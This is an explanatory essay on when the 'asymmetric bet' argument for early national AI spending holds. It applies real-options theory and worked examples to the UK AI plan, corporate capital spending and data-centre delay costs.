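# When Asymmetric Bet Arguments for Early National AI Commitments Hold

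## What is the asymmetric bet argument for early national AI commitments?

An asymmetric bet is a commitment whose backers describe the possible loss as small and capped and the possible gain as large. In AI policy, the argument is that governments should spend early because nobody knows how far AI will go, and a country would lose little by investing in AI that disappoints but a great deal by holding back from AI that succeeds. Many governments are now acting on some version of this argument. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) describes states from the Gulf to Southeast Asia buying compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and paying for national models, often without stating what the money should achieve. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

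The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) makes the argument in two short paragraphs. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a start-up investor. Clifford granted that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but judged that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue. He wrote that the risks of investing and preparing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". If progress slows, the country still benefits from using existing AI and from its new infrastructure and trained people. If progress continues, having a stake in advanced AI, and being its "natural home", could decide whether the UK helps to shape science, technology and work or watches other countries do so. Clifford called this "a crucial asymmetric bet" that the UK had to make.

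### What the argument needs

Clifford argued that the UK should invest now because nobody can be sure whether AI progress will continue or slow. If it slows, he reasoned, the money still brings large benefits, so over-investing costs little. If it continues, a country with a stake does far better than one without.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. A minister could accept them and still decide to invest in 2030, to rent what the country needs from foreign firms, or to spend a tenth as much. Comparing the two mistakes doesn't settle the amount either. Under-investing by definition means spending less than one should, so everybody agrees that it is a mistake, but people disagree about how much one should spend. The same passage could introduce a budget of £1 billion or £100 billion without any change in wording.

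To get from "AI may matter enormously" to "commit now", the argument needs five conditions to hold together:

1. **The loss is capped and affordable.** The government can name in advance the most it could lose, and it could bear losing that much.
2. **The gain is large.** If AI goes well, the benefit is many times the outlay.
3. **Committing early raises the country's share of it.** AI might transform the world economy whether or not one country builds anything. Only the extra benefit that the country gets because of its own early commitment counts.
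4. **The chance will not be there later at a similar price.** Otherwise the government could wait, learn more and commit then.
5. **No cheaper step would keep the same chance.** Otherwise the government should take the cheaper step.

In the passage, Clifford explicitly stated only the large gain. He gave a reason to think the loss would be small, but he set no upper limit on it and did not discuss whether the UK could bear it. Elsewhere in the plan, he described the UK as a medium-sized country with "a tight fiscal situation" and concluded that it should attract private capital.

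The passage assumes, in its use of the word "stake", that early commitment raises the country's share, but it doesn't explain how spending would do so. Clifford later gave some support for this in his recommendations. He expected governments that move quickly to be best placed to win data centre investment, and he thought the "learning by doing" that comes with new computing had to happen in the UK if new industries were to grow there. Neither remark is an estimate of how much the UK would lose by waiting two or three years.

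The passage doesn't mention cheaper steps, and the rest of the plan weakens its argument on this point. Clifford accepted that the UK could rely on others to own and run much of its compute. He expected publicly controlled compute to be the smallest part of the total, with the rest coming from privately owned data centres in the UK and from capacity abroad, secured through agreements with friendly countries. If such agreements give a country most of what it wants, the case for owning compute depends on the benefits they can't provide.

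The passage also gives no probabilities, and a lopsided payoff alone doesn't make a bet worthwhile. The usual test is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket costs £10 and has a one-in-four chance of paying £60. Its expected value is 0.25 × £60 − £10 = £5, so the buyer gains on average. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected value is 0.1 × £60 − £10 = −£4, so the ticket is a bad buy even though the buyer still risks only £10 for a prize of £60. Clifford's remark that experts expect rapid progress gives some indication of the odds, but the bet depends on the probability that the UK gains because it committed early, which is lower than the probability that AI advances.

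### What governments commit to

A commitment here is spending or a promise that a government cannot fully take back. In AI policy it can mean paying for compute that the state controls, helping private firms build domestic data centres, or backing frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. Who pays, and how much, varies widely. The British figures below come from the UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

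| Object | Order of magnitude, January 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for public use | £2 billion, to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030 | The state |
| Data centres | £28.2 billion of investment in five AI Growth Zones, areas with quicker planning and easier access to power | Chiefly private firms; the state gives £5 million per zone, plus energy discounts in Scotland and North East England |
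| Frontier labs and firms that might become them | Up to £500 million, through a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in UK AI companies | The state |

For compute, the state bears the whole loss if demand never comes. The £2 billion caps only one round of spending. Clifford wrote that the country would have to "run to stand still" because AI work needs more and more computing, and he recommended a 10-year investment commitment partly for that reason. A government that wants to keep its position therefore has to pay again, so it should count the later rounds it would find hard to refuse as part of the possible loss.

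Data centres look like the best bet of the three. The targeted public money for the five zones is £25 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the £28.2 billion, and it goes to local adoption of AI rather than to the buildings. That figure excludes the energy discounts and the use of land and grid capacity that other users might have wanted. More importantly, the state's loss is small partly because firms are making the bet, and those firms also collect most of the gain. Host countries compete for the same projects, and Christoph argues that a government offering cheap electricity and a tax holiday hands the value of its scarce power and land to the investor.

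The difficulty with the labs is scale. Ministers described the Sovereign AI Unit as a way of securing the UK's stake in frontier AI, echoing Clifford's passage. Yet Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion this year, and that analysts expect more than $720 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together. The unit's £500 million budget is well under one per cent of Alphabet's figure. The comparison is rough, since an investor can buy a useful share of a young company for far less than it costs to build Google's data centres. Still, the unit's budget will not create a rival to the leading labs. The commitment therefore clearly caps the loss, but the case that it will raise the country's share of the gain is weak.

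### The company's version and the vendor's version

Companies make the same argument about their own spending. On Alphabet's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024, a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry was about to go from too little AI capacity to too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that the risk of spending too little was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 earnings transcript*, 2024). He reasoned that the infrastructure has a long useful life and that Alphabet could use it for other purposes if AI disappointed.

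Pichai's words "for us" matter because Alphabet can limit its loss by moving spare machines to Search, YouTube or its cloud business. A government that overbuilds can turn to universities, hospitals and ministries, but they may lack the staff and projects to use what it bought. Christoph describes a data centre that no laboratory uses as producing "little beyond electricity bills".

By 2026 Alphabet's argument had moved from reuse to timing. Ruth Porat, the company's president and chief investment officer, told a conference that October, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Clifford's passage lacks this condition, that the chance will not be there later. Porat had evidence for it in Alphabet's case, since the company described itself as short of capacity and its cloud revenue had grown 82% to $24.8 billion in the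 second quarter. A country deciding whether to build usually doesn't have paying customers already waiting.

The strategy is costly even for Alphabet. Capital spending pushed its free cash flow to minus $5.9 billion in that quarter, its first negative quarter in more than 20 years as a public company, and its share price fell more than 6% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July. Chris Wood, the head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the AI boom will most likely end in massive capital destruction in the US because cheaper Chinese models will take the business. Porat answered that a firm cannot be short of capacity because of strong demand and also be unable to earn a return. Shontell thinks that Alphabet can afford such bets and that not making them may be the bigger risk for it, but that many players with less capital are vulnerable. Governments have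 to judge which of these groups they resemble. A government that can borrow cheaply is closer to Alphabet in its access to capital, but hospitals and pensions compete for the same money.

Alphabet's executives also have a commercial interest in this argument. Pichai was answering analysts who doubted the company's spending, and Porat counted governments among the sources of demand for its compute.

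Chip makers have a more obvious interest. In February 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells most AI chips, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. When asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, he recommended building infrastructure and putting the country's language and culture into its own language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said, according to NVIDIA's account of the event.

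NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* has since developed the idea into a national AI strategy with five elements. These are a conviction that domestic AI is critical, a skilled workforce, models trained on local data, a local network of investors and firms, and locally owned "AI factories", the company's name for data centres that train and run AI. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, noted in July that the trend means a growing market for NVIDIA's chips and software. NVIDIA's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure of a year earlier.

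Huang's version of the argument leaves out the possibility that AI progress slows, whereas Clifford argued that the spending would pay off even then. NVIDIA presents AI factories as essential infrastructure, like earlier national investments in transport and communications. A government that accepts that description no longer sees a bet, because countries don't wait to see whether roads will be useful. It stops considering the uncertainty that made the decision difficult, and so has no reason to compare owning with renting. Christoph calls Huang "an interested advocate" who may be right, and advises ministers not to take the vendor's word for it. The same caution seems right for every speaker here, including the government that commissioned Clifford's plan. It had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, and Clifford wrote that it was hard to imagine meeting that ambition without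 AI.

### Buying an option and exercising one

The limit on a government's loss depends on what it can recover and whether it can stop paying. Economists use several terms for this that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

A sunk cost is money that the government cannot recover whatever it decides next, such as the difference between a chip's purchase price and its current resale value. It is therefore no reason to continue a project. A decision is irreversible if the government cannot return to where it stood before. Even a decision that costs little can be irreversible, for example when a region gives its last spare grid connection to one user for thirty years. Lock-in is a position that has become hard to leave for technical, contractual or political reasons. Clifford recommended that public computing systems use several hardware suppliers because of this risk. Lock-in is the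 most dangerous of the three for anyone relying on a capped loss, because a locked-in government may go on paying long after the project has plainly failed.

An option is a right without an obligation. Suppose a developer pays a landowner £20,000 for the right to buy a field at an agreed price within two years. If the grid operator refuses a connection, the developer doesn't buy the field and loses the £20,000. If the operator grants one, the developer buys the field at the agreed price, even if its market value has doubled. The developer buys the option by paying the fee and exercises it by buying the field.

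The asymmetry in the field example comes from the contract, which caps the developer's loss at a small amount while the possible gain grows with the price of land. Buying the field ends this protection. The developer then owns land that may fall in value and has probably made commitments to builders and lenders. Christoph applies the same idea to AI budgets, describing some spending as "a small payment now for the right to act later", and adds that options have prices and expiry dates. He wants ministries to fund small, staged bets, each with a date on which they must renew or close it.

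Clifford's passage uses "investing" for both kinds of spending. Choosing a site, arranging its power and securing planning permission is close to buying an option, since the state can do all this before construction begins and abandon the site at modest cost. A 10-year commitment to buy and run compute is much closer to exercising one. The small, capped loss in the argument properly applies to the option. Advocates who call a full commitment an asymmetric bet are combining the option's loss with the full commitment's gain, and they need to explain why the government should not simply buy the option.

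## Why can waiting beat a bet with a positive expected value?

A government that can build a data centre today can often build much the same one in two years. It therefore already has the option, without having paid for it, to wait, watch how AI develops, and then decide whether to build. The usual test, whether building has a positive expected value, compares building now with never building and leaves out the possibility of building later.

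Suppose a government is considering spending £10 billion to build public compute. In two years it will learn whether the capacity is worth £24 billion, because researchers, hospitals and firms want all of it, or only £4 billion, because few of them want it. The government puts the probability of the higher value at 0.4 and of the lower value at 0.6. Once it has built the compute, it cannot recover any of the £10 billion. The £4 billion is the benefit the country would still get from the capacity if demand were low.

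If the government builds now, it pays 10 for capacity worth 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 4 = 12 on average, so its expected gain is 2. The bet is asymmetric because the government ends up either 14 ahead or 6 behind.

Suppose instead that the government waits two years for the news. If the news is good, the government pays 10 for capacity worth 24 and gains 14. If the news is bad, it builds nothing and loses nothing. The spending and the benefits both come two years later, so the government divides both by 1.1, a discount of about 5% a year. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 14 / 1.1 = 5.1.

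Waiting has an expected value 3.1 higher than betting now, and that difference is the option value of waiting. The government uses the same odds in both calculations, so the difference doesn't come from greater pessimism. Waiting avoids a 0.6 chance of losing 6, which adds 3.6 to the expected value, but it also delays the good outcome, which subtracts 0.5.

The result also holds across a wide range of probabilities. With these payoffs, building now has a positive expected value whenever the chance of the good outcome is above 30%, but it beats waiting only when that chance is above 82.5%. Between those two thresholds, a finance ministry that builds whenever the expected value is positive will build too early, even if it calculates that value correctly.

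The spread of the outcomes drives the result. In the table, the probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6 and the average value stays at 12, and only the gap between the two outcomes changes.

| Worth if good / if bad | Commit now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 12 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 24 / 4 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 30 / 0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

When there is nothing to learn, waiting only postpones a good project, so the government should build. As the possible outcomes move further apart, the value of committing stays at 2 while the value of waiting rises. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper from an AI investment firm, proves a general version of this for companies adopting AI, showing that a wider spread of outcomes around the same average makes waiting more valuable but does not change the value of deploying immediately.

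The uncertainty about AI that Clifford's argument starts from is therefore by itself a reason to wait if a few more years would reduce some of it.

### A bigger prize barely changes the answer

Advocates might reply that 24 is far too low a value for the good outcome, because a stake in AI could be worth several times as much if AI transforms the economy. The next table raises that value and keeps everything else the same, including the loss of 6 in the bad outcome.

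| Worth if good | Commit now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| 109 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 150 | 52.4 | 50.9 |

The payoff from the good outcome would have to rise from 24 to 109 for committing now to be worth as much as waiting. The government would then stand to gain 99 or lose 6, with an expected gain of 36 on an outlay of 10, but it would still do no better by committing now than by waiting.

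A bigger prize adds little to the case for committing early because a government that waits collects it too. Committing early brings the prize two years sooner, which is worth one eleventh of the net gain. If the government did not discount the future, waiting would stay ahead by 3.6 no matter how large the prize was.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for an investor who can either commit to a project that cannot be undone or wait one period for more information. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the base case, the cost of delay is 0.5 and the expected mistake is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so waiting is better. With a prize of 109, the cost of delay rises to 3.6, so committing and waiting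 are equally good.

Economists call this the "bad news principle", from the version that Bernanke (1983) published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Good news doesn't affect the calculation because an investor who commits and then hears good news has no regrets. Bernanke treated the cost of delay as a fixed rise in the price of building, so in his model the size of the upside has no effect on the choice between building now and later. In the worked example it has a slight effect, because a two-year delay costs more when the upside is larger.

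Bernanke concluded that present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. An investor may be right to postpone a project with an arbitrarily large present value, and right to start one today whose present value is small but positive. The smaller project might carry little risk of bad news, or the investor might lose a lot by delaying it.

Bernanke's main illustration is a country that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel that may not last. The country can build energy-using machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn more if it survives. Either kind always earns something, while idle resources earn nothing, yet the best plan can be to build neither for some years because the wrong machine can't be converted into the right one. Bernanke then multiplied the payoff of the energy-saving machines by a hundred,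 and that of the energy-using machines by a thousand if the cartel collapses and by ten if it survives. Both kinds became far more valuable, but investment would probably fall to zero, because the gap between the right machine and the wrong one grew even faster.

A government deciding what compute to build can be in a similar position. It may be sure that AI will matter enormously and still not know whether the country will need chips for training models or for running them, or whether it will need one large site or many small ones.

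Expecting faster progress can even strengthen the case for delay. Suppose faster progress adds 10 to the good outcome for a system built in two years, while a system built today can capture only a fifth of that improvement. The value of committing now rises from 2 to 2.8, while the value of waiting rises from 5.1 to 8.7. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". If early deployment teaches the adopter nothing extra, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that a later purchase will be worthwhile is higher than the share of future improvement that today's system would capture. So the expectation of rapid progress, which Clifford gave as a reason to invest, could support either investing now or waiting, depending on how much of the later improvement today's equipment could capture.

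### From nature reserves to an investment rule

This reasoning began with public decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area. A society that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who is not averse to risk should count the lost chance to use later information as a cost of development. They called the value of that chance quasi-option value.

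Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and treat the average as certain. Henry showed that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often. In the worked example, a planner who values the capacity at 12, forgetting that it will be worth either 24 or 4, will build at once.

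In the same example, if the government had to decide today whether to build in two years, the plan would be worth 2 / 1.1 = 1.8. If it can decide after the news, the plan is worth 5.1. The difference of 3.3 is the quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth to a government that has not yet built. The option value of waiting is slightly smaller, at 3.1, because postponing a project worth 2 lowers its value by 0.2.

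Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel brought the idea to business investment in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In their model, the project's value keeps changing, rather than being settled on a known date, and the investor can build at any time. With plausible numbers, the investor should often wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this the standard treatment in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, identified the two features that make the theory apply so widely: most investment spending is sunk, which makes mistakes costly, and the investor can usually delay it, which makes waiting an option.

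The rule itself takes only a few steps. Call the current value of the finished project V and its fixed cost I. The investor picks a trigger, V*, and builds when V first reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, V* − I, but the investor has to wait longer for it and may never get there. Let b stand for how quickly that second effect bites: if the investor raises the trigger by 1%, a pound that it would receive on reaching the trigger loses b% of its value today. Raising the trigger by 1% also adds 1% of V* to the profit. At the best trigger the gain and the loss cancel, so V* = b × (V* − I). Rearranging gives the investment rule:

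V* = b / (b − 1) × I

Since b is always greater than 1, the trigger is always higher than the cost. The value of b depends on the interest rate r, the volatility s (the typical size of yearly percentage changes in V) and the payout rate d, which is the share of the project's value that a finished project yields each year and that an investor who waits has to forgo:

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[ ((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s² ]

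When the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%, the terms in r − d vanish and b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/s²). At 20% volatility, s² is 0.04, so b = 1/2 + √2.25 = 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, s² is 0.16, so b is about 1.37 and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost. The ordinary test would approve a data centre costing 10 if it were worth anything over 10, but here it would have to be worth 20 in the first case and about 37 in the second.

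Higher volatility raises the threshold because it improves the chance that V will reach a high trigger fairly soon. It also makes deep falls more likely, but an investor who hasn't built loses nothing when V falls. Tewari derives the same formula for a firm deciding when to deploy AI and proves that the threshold always rises with volatility. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold because the investor gives up more by waiting. Doubling the rate to 8% cuts the threshold at 20% volatility from 2 to about 1.4 times cost.

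In the worked example, the capacity is worth 12 on average, or 1.2 times its cost of 10. If both outcomes grew in proportion, the government should commit once the average reached about 23, or 2.3 times the cost. The spread between 24 and 4 corresponds to a volatility of roughly 58% a year, at which the formula gives a threshold of 6 times the cost. The thresholds differ because all the news in the example arrives within two years, while in the formula there is always more to wait for. A government facing one large question with a likely answer date should therefore use a much lower threshold than the formula gives.

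It would also struggle to supply the formula's inputs. An oil company can estimate volatility from the price of crude, but nobody trades public data centres in a way that reveals how much their value moves. The formula is more useful for showing how large a sensible margin can be than for working out whether a given project's margin is large enough.

### What the rule takes for granted

Dixit and Pindyck's basic model assumes a single investor, with no rival to take the site, the customers or the supply of chips while it waits. It also assumes that the option to invest never expires, that the investor can learn by watching without building, and that it can recover nothing once it has built. Relaxing any of these assumptions usually shortens the best wait. For instance, if the supplier's offer closes tonight, the government in the example is choosing between 2 and nothing, so it should build.

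Arrow and Fisher could treat preservation as the choice that kept options open, because a forest left standing this year would still be there next year. But advocates of early AI commitments think a country that stays out now may be unable to enter later. If they are right, waiting destroys options too, and both choices are hard to reverse.

Critics of delay often attack the assumption that governments will learn more by waiting. Bernanke said explicitly that uncertainty gives no reason to wait if it is unlikely to shrink soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns decision-makers not to hold out for expert consensus on advanced AI, since the disagreement may last until events settle it. If ministers wait two years and learn nothing, they have lost time without any benefit.

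To account for this worry in the worked example, suppose clear news arrives in two years only with some probability, and that otherwise the government knows exactly what it knows today and builds anyway, for an expected gain of 2. Waiting then breaks even when the chance of clear news is one in eighteen, and the government should wait if the chance is higher. The threshold is low because the government loses very little from a two-year delay in the base case. When it would lose a lot by waiting, the chance of learning something matters far more.

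A minister may also need to learn less than the forecasters do. Experts can disagree for a decade about when AI will match human abilities, but the minister may only need to know whether the country's researchers and public services would use a given machine to capacity. That can be partly judged from the queues for existing public systems. A harder objection to waiting is that some knowledge comes only from doing. Bernanke left "learning-by-doing" out of his model but noted that it could be a reason to invest under uncertainty, and Clifford's plan relies on the same point. This is an argument for getting experience, though, and a small trial might provide enough.

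Bernanke also extended his rule to projects that an investor can build in parts, as a government can with compute. The investor should keep adding capacity until the cost of waiting equals the expected cost of finding that it has too much. One version represents the investor's experience as an urn of white and black marbles, and each new observation adds a marble. When the urn holds few marbles, each new one changes the investor's estimate a great deal, so the investor should build less for now. A country with little record of public demand for AI is in this position, and it may have good reason to build the part it is nearly sure to use and put off the rest.

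### Do organisations exposed to AI actually wait?

In *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026), Gandhi, Kedia, Lu and colleagues looked for the effect in company data. They compared firms by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do, before and after ChatGPT's public launch in late 2022. Tewari reports that the more exposed firms reduced investment after the launch, and that the researchers attribute this to the option to wait when nobody knows how costly or successful the new technology will be.

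A companion study by an overlapping team, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives a sense of the size of that uncertainty. The researchers measured credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders require over government debt, on US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024, two years on either side of the launch. After the launch, spreads widened by nearly 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, relative to similar but less exposed firms. Earlier research had found effects of 4 to 6 basis points from shocks to government policy. On the $1.74 trillion of bonds that highly exposed firms had outstanding, the difference comes to about $1.39 billion a year in interest. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier, the effect was close to zero.

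The share prices of the same firms went up. Gandhi and colleagues explain both movements by arguing that ChatGPT gave exposed firms an option to reorganise their work around AI, at unknown cost and with unknown odds of success. Shareholders gain from a wide range of possible outcomes because their losses are limited, while lenders bear the bad outcomes and have no share in the best ones. This fits the theory well, but it concerns borrowing costs and does not show that firms postponed anything.

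The fall in investment is more relevant but harder to interpret. Exposed firms might have cut spending because they expected AI to take their customers, or because they needed fewer offices and machines for a smaller workforce. Higher borrowing costs could also have reduced investment, even if firms weren't deliberately waiting. The result is consistent with firms keeping the option to invest later, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

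Some firms have not waited. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, measured attitudes to AI from the quarterly earnings calls of listed US companies. They found that growth in capital spending and research funding came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Option theory can explain these companies' decisions too. Each quarter of delay cost Alphabet revenue because it already had customers waiting. A retailer unsure whether AI will change its back office loses much less by holding off.

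Electricity suppliers fall between these two cases. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, modelled an investor who chooses how fast to build power stations while demand from data centres grows unpredictably. Even as demand rises, the investor may hold back because forecasts are uncertain, construction may be delayed, and each new plant may lower the price the investor's existing plants receive. In the region run by PJM, the largest US grid operator, forecast demand for 2028–29 rose by roughly 2 gigawatts, while the July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply. Investors' caution may be sensible for them, but it raises household bills, and a government would have to count that cost even though a power company need not.

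The logic of waiting applies to states much as it does to firms. Arrow and Fisher wrote about public choices, and Bernanke described an energy-importing country run by a central planner, adding that competitive markets would follow the same path. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also has a planner who chooses investment for a whole economy. When that planner is unsure how much work AI will automate, they may invest more cautiously and less overall.

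Evidence about how firms behave applies less well to governments. A firm weighs its own profit, but a government should also count benefits to hospitals, universities and national security, which may make delay more harmful. A government also creates some of the uncertainty that makes others wait. Pindyck stressed the importance of stability for governments that want to stimulate private investment. A state that wants private data centres may therefore achieve more by settling its planning and energy rules than by building data centres itself first.

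The greatest difference between companies and governments may be in following through. Waiting is worth 5.1 in the example only if the government returns to the decision in two years, reads the news correctly and builds if the news is good. A company with a regular investment review can probably manage that. By then, a ministry may have a new minister or a smaller budget, or the Treasury may have spent the money on something else. If the government would act on good news less than about 39% of the time, waiting is worth less than 2, and building now is better.

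## What does a country lose by waiting?

In the worked example, the country loses little by waiting because the same £10 billion buys the same capacity two years later. Advocates of early commitment doubt that the later purchase would be as good. If by then the chips cost more, the firms have settled elsewhere, or a foreign government has cut off the technology, inaction would be irreversible too.

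### Why inaction can be irreversible

Environmental economists faced this problem when they applied the logic of waiting to global warming. Arrow and Fisher's planner could always develop the land later, but in climate policy neither acting nor waiting is fully reversible. If a government makes power companies install expensive equipment and warming turns out to be mild, nobody gets the money back. If it does nothing, the extra greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years.

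Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, called these two effects sunk costs and "sunk benefits". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Ignoring sunk costs biases it towards acting now, and ignoring sunk benefits (the lasting damage that early action prevents) biases it towards doing nothing. In AI policy, the sunk benefit is a position that the country could win now but not later.

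*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that the prospect of better information favours the choice that keeps more options open only in some cases, not in general as economists had first expected. It compares two people who have the same doubts today, one of whom will learn more before the next decision. If the choice is all-or-nothing and only one of the two options fixes the future, better information can only favour the other, because someone who has already committed can't use what they learn. The base case of the worked example has this form.

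When the question is how much to commit, the prospect of better information later can raise or lower the best commitment today. Epstein looked at how much one more unit of commitment today adds to the best result a person can expect later, given the beliefs they might hold by then. Better information raises the best commitment today if that added value is a convex function of those beliefs (its graph curves upwards), and lowers it if the function is concave. If it is neither, the effect depends on the details. For example, a saver can't save tomorrow what they spend today, yet the prospect of learning more doesn't always make them spend less.

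*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) includes both irreversibilities in one model of pollution. The planner may want to emit less than usual to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less than usual in pollution control to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that faster learning favours lower emissions now if pollution control has no sunk cost, but the effect is ambiguous if part of the cost is sunk.

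Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In the working paper of the same title, they added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, a planner who expects to learn more should cut emissions less today. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that irreversibility favours flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognise. On any of these results, pointing out that inaction is irreversible does not settle the question, and a minister still needs to know how large each loss is.

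In Pindyck's example, a policy with a sunk cost of $2 billion would end all emissions of a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. Under his formula, the government should act once the damage exceeds $16 if there is no uncertainty. With 20% volatility the threshold is $32, so the government should wait. If the pollutant never decayed, which would make inaction as irreversible as possible, the government should still wait, because the threshold would only fall to about $21.

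In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to the cost of cutting all future emissions, whereas waiting another month adds only one month of pollution. The same reasoning applies to AI if a country falls behind gradually, but not if a short delay can lose everything at once. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, discussed such cases, in which damage is barely noticeable until it passes a tipping point whose position nobody knows. He thought this was a reason to act earlier and more strongly, but added that it doesn't settle how much earlier or how strongly.

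### How much would waiting have to forfeit?

The worked example can include both a gradual loss and a sudden one. Suppose first that a government that builds in two years loses a share f of the good outcome because others have already taken part of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (24 × (1 − f) − 10) / 1.1, which equals the 2 from committing now when f is about 35%. The government should therefore build today only if waiting would shrink the good outcome from 24 to less than about 15.5.

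Now suppose the later purchase would be just as good, but the government may lose the chance to make it. If the probability of losing that chance is q, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 5.1. This equals 2, the value of buying now, when q is about 61%. A government that thinks it has a 50% chance of being shut out should therefore still wait.

These thresholds are high, but smaller losses add up. If waiting forfeits 20% of the good outcome and carries a 40% risk that the opportunity will close, waiting and building now are equally good. A ministry that might not follow through should also be less willing to wait. If it would act on good news only 70% of the time, a 44% risk of closure is enough to justify building now.

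The size of the prize barely mattered in the base case. But if waiting means losing part of the prize or putting it at risk, the thresholds fall quickly as the prize grows.

| Worth if good | Build now if waiting forfeits more than | Or if the chance closes with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 35% | 61% |
| 35 | 21% | 30% |
| 50 | 12% | 15% |
| 80 | 4% | 4% |

Clifford's asymmetry is therefore a good argument when there is evidence that a country loses something by waiting. With a prize of 50, a one-in-six chance of being shut out would be enough to justify committing early. A minister who claims a prize of 50 still has to defend the claim that the country itself would gain that much.

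The investment formula leads to a similar conclusion. With an interest rate of 4% and volatility of 40%, raising the payout rate (the share of value lost in each year of waiting) from 4% to 20% lowers the investment threshold from about 3.7 times the project's cost to about 1.5 times. An investor who waited two years at 20% would lose about a third of the project's value, close to the 35% in the example. Even at that rate, a project costing 10 should be worth about 15 before anyone builds it.

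### What a year of delay costs a data centre

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of delay comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It models the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The model assumes that the owner fills the data centre with NVIDIA GB200 chips, rents them out at about $10 an hour at first, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. It adds up costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a final sale value, and discounts everything at about 6% a year after inflation.

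A one-year delay costs the US version of this data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value of roughly $10 billion. That is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or if it went without the usual state tax breaks ($338 million). Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that companies choose sites mainly by time to power, which runs from a data centre's approval to its first running chips. The table also gives the date chips would start running if a country approved a site in January 2027.

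| Country | Time to power | First chips if approved in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | November 2028 |
| United States | 24 months | January 2029 |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | November 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 months | May 2030 |
| Germany | 42 months | July 2030 |

The estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based them on past projects, announced schedules and judgement, and have moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. They left out early planning and land permits, so a government starting from nothing would need longer. The estimate for the Emirates also does not account for the war with Iran.

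The $550 million measures an investor's loss, so it is a weaker reason for governments to hurry than it sounds. The site would take in almost $200 million a month at full capacity, and a delayed owner still collects most of that money later. At a 6% discount rate, postponing any stream of income by a year lowers its value by 5.7%. Carnegie's 5.5% is therefore little more than the effect of discounting, which the worked example already includes. Raising the example's discount rate from 5% to 6% a year lowers the value of waiting only from 5.1 to 5.0.

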